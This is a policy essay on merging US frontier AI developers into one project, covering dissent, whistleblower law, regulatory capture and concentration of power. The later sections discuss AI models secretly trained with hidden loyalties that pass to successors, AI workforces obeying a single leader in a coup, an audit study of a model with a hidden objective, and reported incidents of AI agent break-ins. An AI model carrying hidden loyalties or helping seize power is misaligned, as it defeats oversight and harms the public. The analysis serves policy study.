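Economists call a market with only one buyer a *monopsony*. An employer's power over pay depends on how many people would leave if it paid less. If 4% of its staff would eventually leave after a 1% pay cut, the most profitable wage is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of what an additional worker brings in. If only 1% would leave, it is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. An employer with that much power can also make the job worse in other ways, for example by ignoring objections.

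Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year and could earn $950,000 at a rival or $300,000 outside frontier AI. Resigning on principle costs the engineer $50,000 a year while the rival exists, but $700,000 a year after a merger that leaves no rival. Managers know that few people will give up that much.

Some technology companies have tried to gain this power without merging. In the second half of the 2000s, Apple, Google, Intel and others agreed not to recruit each other's staff. The Justice Department made them stop in 2010, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. Merging three AI companies would have much the same effect on their staff.

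Contracts and secrecy rules can make dissent even harder. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a competitor, so researchers can move freely between its AI companies. A project in another state might be able to enforce them. A classified project could require security clearances, whose holders promise to keep classified information secret for life. An engineer who left could then say that something was wrong but might not be allowed to say what it was.

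A merger would give striking staff more leverage. If everyone at Anthropic stopped work today, OpenAI and Google would carry on, but a strike at the merged project would halt most American frontier development. Federal employees cannot legally strike, however. When about 13,000 air traffic controllers did so in 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. A private contractor's employees could strike legally, but AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and managers will have less to fear from a strike as AI takes over more of the research.

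### Dissent in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was a secret US project to build a dangerous technology, and its scientists tried both leaving and speaking up. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and let him leave only if he did not tell his colleagues the real reason, so his resignation could not prompt them to reconsider their own work.

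In July 1945, 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard. They urged President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had heard the terms in detail and refused to surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed the petition, and Truman never saw it. The government then kept it classified for more than a decade. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 were free to publish their petition.

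Even a famous scientist could lose his position. In 1954 the US government revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings that dwelt on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after he died.

These events happened during a world war and the early Cold War, and a project today would face more scrutiny. But its founders would probably justify it by pointing to the race with China, which would give its managers a similar excuse to treat dissent as a security problem.

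### What departures from AI companies have achieved

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. Their departure created a developer that put more emphasis on safety, but OpenAI lost some of the people best placed to change it.

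Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on aligning future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of work. If OpenAI had been the only developer, Leike would have had to choose between staying there and giving up research on frontier models.

Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had to choose between speaking freely and keeping nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". He later founded the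 AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts that both critics and supporters of the companies use. He could be useful after leaving without a rival developer to join, as long as he was free to talk.

The most widely read resignation was Jacob Coxon's, in September 2026. He had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and concluded that neither was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. Moving to a competitor had not solved the problem for Coxon, since both companies were in the same race.

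Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The posts also encouraged others to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more worried. In a 1993 essay, Hirschman described exit encouraging voice in a similar way in East Germany, where emigration had weakened the opposition for decades, but the flood of people leaving in 1989 set off protests among those who stayed.

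Within days, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and said three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The roundup also reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon. A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but the companies were also disclosing new break-ins by their agents that month, which gave people a reason to believe the warning.

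Objecting without leaving has a weaker record. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about poor oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes arguments inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even when this was costly. If the project were classified, the press might never learn of such arguments.

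### Whether departures made the race worse

Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in the summer of 2026, no longer feels confident that the company has made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers models to distil, and pressuring OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its rivals also gives it a reason to distrust them, which makes cooperation harder. If this is right, the staff who left OpenAI to found Anthropic may have done more harm than good by leaving.

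In Gan's model, adding a third laboratory raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. On that estimate, Anthropic would have to make the industry much safer in other ways just to offset the risk its existence adds. But in Polborn's model, a third developer slightly lowers the risk. Neither model includes the contributions Zarkesh credits Anthropic with, such as valuable alignment research, precedents for transparency and the recent delay to its own training. They also leave out whether another company would have taken Anthropic's place.

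The objection applies most strongly to staff who leave to found a new company. Neither Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic nor Kokotajlo's departure added an AI developer, although Leike's move helped an existing competitor. A government could therefore keep much of the benefit of exit without adding to the race, as long as people who leave can do useful work elsewhere.

Leaving may also change what people believe. Zarkesh admits to underestimating their own motivated reasoning until after quitting, and says few people leave Anthropic. A project that almost nobody left would have fewer former staff who could explain its blind spots to outsiders.

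### What the law protects

American law protects people who report crimes better than people who report dangers. This is a problem in AI because building a dangerous model is often legal. The dangers an employee can safely report, and to whom, depend on the employer:

| Employer | Main protection for a warning about a danger that breaks no law | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI company in California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Covers safety staff and catastrophic risks only |
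| Ordinary federal agency | Whistleblower Protection Act | Classified details must go through approved channels |
| Contractor to such an agency | A separate law for federal contractors | Excludes work for intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence agency | Rules for reporting to inspectors general and Congress | Staff generally cannot take retaliation to court |

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The danger must be "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law would probably not have covered Coxon, who trained models and addressed the public. It might not have covered a safety engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in either, since nobody died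 and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Federal law uses the broader standard of a "substantial and specific" danger, but the Whistleblower Protection Act applies only to government employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the standard to private AI companies. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, now also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Covering contractors would matter if a private company ran the merged project for the government. Congress has been slow with AI legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Newsroom America reports that a separate Senate bill to expand protections for contractors was on the House's list for 30 November.

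Moving AI development into an ordinary federal agency could therefore give engineers a broader right to warn than they have now. But California probably could not enforce SB 53 against a federal agency, and a project inside an intelligence agency would also fall outside the Whistleblower Protection Act. The government could also end an engineer's career by revoking their security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. Later law forbids agencies from revoking clearances in retaliation, but appeals stay within the executive branch, which would also own the project.

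Proving retaliation is difficult even without secrecy. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she disputes its explanation. Colleagues who see such a dispute may decide to keep quiet whichever side is right.

### What would have to replace exit

Whistleblower laws protect the person who objects, but they don't make managers listen. A company that ignores a good engineer today may lose that engineer to a rival, and a merged project with no American rival would not face that cost. A plan for the merger should therefore give objections some power of their own, as well as protecting the people who make them:

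- **Somewhere else to work.** The government could fund research institutes that study frontier models without training new ones, and pay well enough for a senior engineer to afford the move. Their staff would need clearances and access to the project's models, or their knowledge would soon be out of date.
- **A way around the managers.** Any employee or contractor should be able to take a warning, with its classified details, to an inspector general and a committee of Congress. The warning should not have to allege a crime.
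- **Protection for clearances.** Someone outside the project should decide whether an employee who has raised a concern keeps a clearance, and the employee should stay on full pay until then.
- **Answers in writing.** Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send objections to senior officials through the State Department's Dissent Channel and receive a reply. A polite reply can change nothing, so unresolved technical objections at the AI project should go to safety officials who can stop a training run.
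- **Freedom to criticise.** The project should not use non-disparagement agreements, or take back pay that people have already earned. Its secrecy rules should cover technical details but not the fact that someone resigned over safety.
- **Public numbers.** An outside body should publish how many people left each safety team, how many formal objections staff made and how many led to a change. If thousands of engineers work on the most dangerous technology in the country and none of them objects in a year, inspectors should find out why.

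## Asking whether a regulator could stand up to the only developer

Protecting a project's critics and publishing its safety record do little good if no official can order the project to change. After the merger, an official who gave such an order would have to overrule the only American organisation that trains frontier models.

### How a regulator comes to serve an industry

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run "primarily for its benefit". An industry with political power would often rather have the government keep newcomers out than give it cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. By 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new major airline start since 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for federal licences, yet the number of licensed carriers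 had been falling for decades.

Industries win these fights because each company has far more at stake than each customer. ProMarket (2021), an economics site at the University of Chicago, explains that companies can lobby, fund political campaigns and offer jobs to politicians who leave office. But competing companies each want the others to pay for the lobbying. Suppose a weaker safety rule is worth $90 million to an industry and lobbying for it costs $50 million. Three equal companies would gain $30 million each, so none would pay for the lobbying alone, though they might agree to split the bill. A monopolist would gain the full $90 million, so it would pay the $50 million itself.

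Economists call this regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler "overclaims", according to another ProMarket essay, which seems fair because plenty of rules cost an industry more than they bring it. He was also writing mostly about prices and market entry. A safety regulator can be captured without any lobbying, just because it depends on the firm it regulates.

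To judge an AI model, a regulator needs test records, chips to run the model on and people who have trained something similar. If the competing developers merged, the combined firm would have most of these, so the regulator would depend on it for knowledge. If the firm's managers said a test was impossible, few outsiders could contradict them.

The regulator would also recruit from the project and lose staff to it. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, far less than a senior AI engineer earns. An official who annoys OpenAI today can hope to work for Anthropic, but after the merger, an official who annoyed the project would have no rival developer to join. The government could ban officials from joining the project for a few years after they leave office, but fewer good engineers would then work for the regulator.

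Finally, a regulator can't credibly threaten to close a firm the country needs. In 2002 the US government prosecuted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed, leaving four large firms to audit most big American companies. Three years later one of the four, KPMG, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial, reportedly in part because they feared losing another auditor. A regulator would hesitate even more to shut down the only AI developer.

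### What a regulator learns by comparing firms

A regulator that oversees several firms can use each one to check what the others tell it. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) addresses the problem that a regulated monopoly has little reason to cut its costs. It proposes basing the price each firm receives on the costs of identical firms, so that a firm keeps what it saves. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, does something similar when it pays hospitals a set amount for each type of case.

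Suppose the government pays three AI developers to run a required safety test. The test costs $60 million if managers organise it badly and $40 million if they organise it well, but the regulator doesn't know that $40 million is possible. If it pays each developer's own costs, none of them has a reason to cut costs. If it pays each developer the average cost of the other two, a developer that cuts its cost to $40 million while the others stay at $60 million makes a $20 million profit. The other two receive $50 million each and lose $10 million each, so they cut their costs as well, and the government ends up paying each developer $40 million.

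With a single developer, the regulator has no average to use. It can pay whatever the project spends, which will probably be $60 million, or it can guess. If it guesses too high, it wastes money. If it guesses $30 million, the project will have to skimp on the test.

A cheap test may also be a bad one, so the regulator has to compare results as well. Suppose it plants 100 known flaws in test versions of each developer's models, and the three developers find 90, 85 and 55 of them. Even if the regulator doesn't know how hard the flaws are to find, the first two results show that 55 isn't the best anyone could do. If the three developers were merged into one project, its managers could claim that 55 was the best possible, and the regulator would have no other results to check that against.

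Even when there are several developers, comparing them has limits, because they may agree to report high costs and slow timetables, or they may share blind spots. After a merger, the regulator could still run its tests on Chinese open-weight models, as CAISI already does. But Chinese developers would not show an American official their safety budgets and repair records, and figures from before the merger would soon be out of date.

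### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned Hanford and the bomb laboratories, also had two conflicting jobs in civilian nuclear power. A 1954 law required it both to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and to decide whether the stations were safe.

The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff fell behind in the 1960s. A history published by its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes fierce competition between General Electric and Westinghouse, which sold reactors at a loss to win customers. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulators' caseload grew by about 600% and their numbers by about 50%, so each had nearly five times as much work. Some of the new reactors were also five times as powerful as any operating when they were designed.

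Size mattered because nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt. Engineers had expected the thick containment building around a reactor to hold the radioactivity even then, but in 1967 an AEC task force reported that in a large reactor it might not. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which was supposed to flood the core with fresh water. There was very little experimental evidence that it would work.

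The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but the project kept falling behind schedule. The AEC moved money from this and other safety research to the breeder reactor, a new type meant to produce more fuel than it used, over the objections of its own regulators. Milton Shaw controlled both reactor development and safety research. Critics accused his division of forbidding safety researchers to speak directly to the regulatory staff. Shaw had trained under Rickover at Naval Reactors, so good training was evidently not enough when one office had to deliver a new reactor and also fund research that might cast doubt on the old ones.

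In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model, with an electrically heated core nine inches long instead of 12 feet. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. Nobody had predicted this result, so it cast doubt on the calculations behind every licence. It did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

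The AEC tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly. It was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and utilities were complaining about slow licensing. It kept the test results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The rules limited how hot reactors could run and made some plants reduce power. But when news of the tests came out, the Union of Concerned Scientists called the rules vague and meaningless, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts.

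Public hearings followed in 1972 and 1973. They took 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages, and led to small but important changes in the rules.

The AEC may have been right about the cooling systems. The Idaho reactor ran its first full test in December 1978, 15 years after planning began, and the results suggested that the official calculations had been cautious. But nobody could have known this in 1971, partly because the AEC had taken money away from the research that would have shown it.

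By then Congress had broken up the AEC. In June 1974 the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) described its regulatory division as "weak and undernourished". Regulation's share of AEC spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors had grown from $9 million of $239 million in 1969 to $54 million of $386 million in 1974, but the development side still managed the regulators' safety research. The committee wanted the new regulator to have its own researchers and guaranteed access to the developers' laboratories. According to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025), President Ford signed the law in October, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975. One was the NRC, and the other took over research and weapons.

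The NRC inherited nearly all its staff from the AEC's regulatory division, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 a presidential commission found serious inadequacies in the NRC too. The split also left the NRC able to license private power stations but without authority over most of the government's own nuclear work. As a result, the agency that owned Hanford was still overseeing its safety decades later, and a national AI project would likewise be overseen by the agency that owned it.

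### Whether one developer is easier to watch

The AEC's overworked regulators are also evidence in favor of a single developer. An agency with 60 inspectors could send 20 to each of three companies or all 60 to a merged project, where they would have only one set of systems to learn. The project's managers also couldn't object that a delay would hand the market to an American rival, though they could still make that argument about China.

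Inspectors who see a problem may still be unable to stop it. The Soviet nuclear regulator had only one reactor industry to watch and could not stand up to it.

An industry with several competing firms can also capture its regulator. Most of Stigler's examples are industries with many companies, such as airlines, trucking and banking, and the AEC put the growth of nuclear power first even though General Electric and Westinghouse were competing hard. A conflict of interest within the agency can do as much damage as a monopoly, and a merged national project would bring both.

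Rival companies at least disagree in public. In the early 1930s, railways wanted states to limit the weight of trucks, while farmers who owned trucks opposed the limits. Stigler found that states with more farm trucks set higher limits. AI developers also disagreed in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. The governor vetoed the bill, but he and the legislators had heard people with frontier experience argue on both sides. If the developers merged, they would mostly hear from one organisation.

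### The charge that safety rules would shut out rivals

In 2026 several critics accused AI companies of seeking regulation to protect themselves. Eric Miller, a technology adviser, made this charge against Anthropic in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing, that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complicated compliance rules, and that restricting open models would force their users to become customers of companies like Anthropic. Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, extended the charge to the industry's leaders in general. Compliance is a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a newcomer may not survive. Coulter's examples include Philip Morris, which lobbied for a tobacco law that banned many of the ways a new brand could advertise.

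The essay Miller was attacking, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, already contained much of Anthropic's answer. Amodei proposed mandatory testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Under his proposal, the government could block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that speeds up those dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. He also warned that companies have captured states before, citing the East India Company. OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023, when he proposed licences for the most capable models and said the rules should not burden small start-ups.

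A threshold does answer the point about the ten-person start-up, which will not be training a frontier model. If testing cost $5 million, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.5% to that of a $1 billion run. This would put smaller frontier developers at a disadvantage, but probably not drive them out of the market. Miller's point about open models is harder to answer. If a later test goes badly, a developer can withdraw a model it sells access to but not one it has given away, so a cautious regulator would block open models more often.

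A rule can protect the public and large companies at the same time. Conversable Economist (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's example of the Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies prove that new drugs are safe, something an established firm can do more easily than a small innovator. Peltzman also cites the banking rules of 2010, which drove many small banks out of business. A rule that would benefit Anthropic therefore isn't necessarily bad.

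Coulter also points out that American airlines predicted more crashes if the government let newcomers compete, but flying became safer. However, when Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, it left safety under the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency Amodei wants to copy. The airlines are therefore a good argument for letting companies compete under a strict safety regulator, and against the merger. The merger plan should also be far more worrying to anyone concerned that testing rules would keep out competitors, because it would bar them by law.

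### What today's regulators could do to a monopolist

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and polices competition. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public at the end of September 2026, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In October it demanded documents from both companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It sought records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony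 from Anthropic's executives, the same day the company was pitching its share offering to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

With records from two developers, the FTC can ask why one found a problem sooner than the other. But it has no power to license models or test them before release. It acts against unfair or deceptive practices, and it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. A private monopoly might make it easier to prove that a practice is unfair, because the FTC must show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm. Customers with no other supplier have fewer ways to avoid it.

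The European Commission has broader powers under the European Union's AI Act. It began with a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty. The Commission could keep the code because most of Meta's competitors had accepted it. If Meta had been the only developer, the Commission might have had to rewrite it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models.

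The two agencies' powers would not all survive a merger:

| Power | Against a private monopolist | Against a US government project |
|---|---|---|
| FTC demands for documents and testimony | Still work | Probably don't, though a contractor might have to answer |
| FTC action over unfair or deceptive practices | Still works if consumers are harmed | Probably doesn't |
| Commission evaluation of a model | Works if the model is on the EU market | The same, except for purely military or national security uses |
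| Commission fines | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Hard to collect, and no more than €15 million if the project sells little |
| Commission orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Work, but Europeans lose the leading American models | The same |

The FTC is weak against a government project partly because its main powers cover people, partnerships and corporations rather than federal agencies. President Trump also dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025, and commissioners who can lose their jobs that way are unlikely to challenge a president's most important project.

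The EU's AI Act could cover even a government-run project, because its definition of a developer includes public authorities. But the Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. A project could therefore avoid European inspectors by keeping its best models, which may also be its most dangerous, for its own use. The Commission would also hesitate to order a model withdrawn, because European hospitals and companies would have few alternatives. Today they could switch to another American developer, but after the merger they would have to choose between Chinese models and weaker ones.

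Congress could fill the gap by putting the national project under an outside licensing body when it approved the merger. The 1974 law set a precedent by letting the NRC license some of the government's own demonstration reactors. But Congress left out the weapons plants, and it might see a project founded to beat China as more like a weapons plant than a power station.

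## Weighing the power a single developer would hold

A merged project could be dangerous even if its AI did exactly what it was told, because only a few people would be giving the instructions. If the project's models were far better than anyone else's in the country, those people might be able to use them to seize power. A regulator could not easily stop them, especially if they already ran the government.

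### How a merger concentrates power

In their paper for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson first consider the loss of American rivals. The merged project would combine the chips, money and staff of all three companies, and nobody else in the country would have similar systems. If OpenAI's managers secretly used an unreleased model to manipulate an election today, Anthropic and Google would have the skill to recognise it and might win customers by exposing it. After the merger, most people with that skill would work for the project.

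Competition also pushes companies to sell good models soon and cheaply, whereas a project with no domestic rival could keep its best models to itself. Suppose the best models double in capability every six months. If competing companies release each model three months after finishing it, their insiders would have models about 1.4 times as capable as the public's, compared with four times for a monopolist that waits a year. Hadshar and Davidson expect this gap to matter much more with future AI than with chatbots, because future AI could give people far more ability to shape their own lives.

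A single project would also be closer to the government. Officials will probably work closely with frontier developers however many there are, but the president can pay more attention to one project than to each of three. The project would have access to more of the government's other resources. The project and the government would also be less able to check each other, and in a national project they would be the same organisation.

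Hadshar and Davidson consider limits on what the project may do, such as restrictions on political lobbying and investment in media companies. They doubt this would be enough, since the project could ignore the limits once it had huge amounts of power.

Competition from the remaining Chinese developers would do little to prevent a coup inside the United States. Their open-weight models might do more, because they would give journalists, state governments and opposition parties AI perhaps six months behind the project's. That would make the monopoly harder to exploit, although free models also make misuse more difficult to prevent.

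### What a coup needs people for

People who seize power usually need many others to cooperate. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers to parliament. Legislators got inside and voted within about three hours to end martial law, partly because soldiers and police were slow to carry out their orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought paper, that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of people who might refuse.

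Suppose a plot fails if anyone involved refuses or talks, and each person has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000 for a plot that needs 1,000 people, and about 60% for one that needs only 50. Real plotters influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative.

The simplest danger is an AI workforce in the army and civil service that openly obeys one leader. Several developers help if the government buys from all of them, so that no single company's models run every army unit. But a president who wants obedient AI can then turn to whichever company is most willing to supply it. A private monopolist's refusal would be harder to get around. A monopoly run by the government would probably not refuse, because its managers would work for the president.

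Someone inside a developer could also train a model to behave normally while secretly serving that person. If the model then helped build its successor, it might pass the loyalty on. More people could try this with three developers than with one. If each developer has a 2% chance of producing such a model, the chance that at least one does is about 6%. But the compromised model would run only part of the country's systems, and the other developers could help investigate it. After a merger, the chance might fall to 2%, but the same hidden loyalty could be in every ministry and army unit.

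Rivals may not be able to detect a secret loyalty in a developer's model from outside. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. A competitor usually has the same limited access as the fourth team, so an independent inspector with full access to a monopolist's models might be more likely to find a secret loyalty than a rival would.

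The number of developers probably matters most for exclusive access, where a few people have sole use of the best AI for hacking, military planning or political persuasion. A rival with a similar model can help defend the country even if it never sells that model. But competition does not guarantee that the public gets the best AI. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping their best models for internal use. There are good safety reasons to do so, but fewer outsiders could then match whatever the company did with those models.

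### What OpenAI's founders tried to prevent

Before OpenAI existed, its founders worried about concentrated power and wanted to spread AI widely, but their plan left the hardest decisions about its use to a very small group. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages released through co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. In May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he proposed, and Musk agreed, that five people, including the two of them, should decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious.

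Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In February 2016 he wrote that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", though his email gave no evidence for this. Two months later he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to help keep AI's power widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". Greg Brockman, another founder, said this might work because many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Hadshar and Davidson's case for several developers relies on much the same idea.

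OpenAI's founders planned to become less open over time. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous might use it. He wrote that everyone should still benefit from the AI. This plan would spread the benefits of AI but leave control with the people who built it.

By July 2017, Brockman expected the work to start in a nonprofit, move to a company, and become a "government project" at an unknown date, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. The founders spent the next two months negotiating over who would control the company.

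Musk wanted to be chief executive, hold a majority of the shares, and have the right to fill four board seats, with three for the other founders. He expected the board to grow to about 16, which would reduce his share of the votes to a quarter, and wrote that his initial control "will change quickly". But under his terms, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his four appointees could therefore have kept him in control by blocking new directors.

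Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in an email that the proposed company structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had said that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. In the same email, they told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk replied that the discussions were over. OpenAI published these emails while defending itself against Musk, so it had a reason to choose ones that made him look bad, but it also included the doubts about Altman.

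The trial in spring 2026 added testimony, most of it from people with a stake in the outcome. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI. Altman also testified that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When the founders asked what would happen to his control after he died, Musk supposedly said that maybe he should pass it to his children. OpenAI had told the same story in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Fortune, 2026).

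Musk's side also presented evidence about control. Former board members testified that they had removed Altman in 2023 partly because he resisted their oversight. Musk testified that he had wanted a counterweight to Google, which had the money, computers and talent (Jamaica Gleaner, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). The jury did not decide who was right. After two hours, it found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), and he said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

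The founders of AI companies could not agree on whom to trust with control, so they started competing companies. OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, and Musk later started xAI. Fear of a monopoly therefore helped create the race that the merger is meant to end. A merger would also restart the argument over who should be in charge, and this time the losers could not start a rival company.

### If power concentrates without a merger

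Power may become concentrated even if the companies stay separate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, testified as an expert for Musk that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead. The lead could grow if AGI speeds up AI research. A three-month lead is small today, but if the leader's research became ten times faster, it could make 30 months of progress at today's speed in the three months the runner-up needed to reach the leader's starting point.

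The more likely it is that one company would pull away from the others without a merger, the less risk a merger adds. Suppose a small group has a 10% chance of seizing power if one developer dominates, and a 2% chance if several stay close together. If there is a 50% chance that one company would pull away without a merger, the risk is 6% without the merger and 10% with it. If that chance is 90%, the risk without the merger is 9.2%, so the merger adds only 0.8 percentage points.

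Hadshar and Davidson don't think dominance by one developer is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. They suggest the government could make the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the leader sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth as much computing power as its best one, after adjusting for better methods. This second measure only works if the leader has rivals. Hadshar and Davidson think such measures could make total dominance very unlikely, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

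A few companies can together hold too much power even if no single one dominates. In February 2026, Dario Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

Those companies could also collude. If the heads of three companies each independently had a 50% chance of joining a plot, all three would join only one time in eight. But one company's help could be enough if the others kept quiet for fear of losing government contracts. Agreements to slow AI development could add to this danger, because they would give executives a reason to meet and experience in acting together. Government observers could attend the meetings, but that would not help if the president were part of the plot.

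### Whether a charter could bind the project
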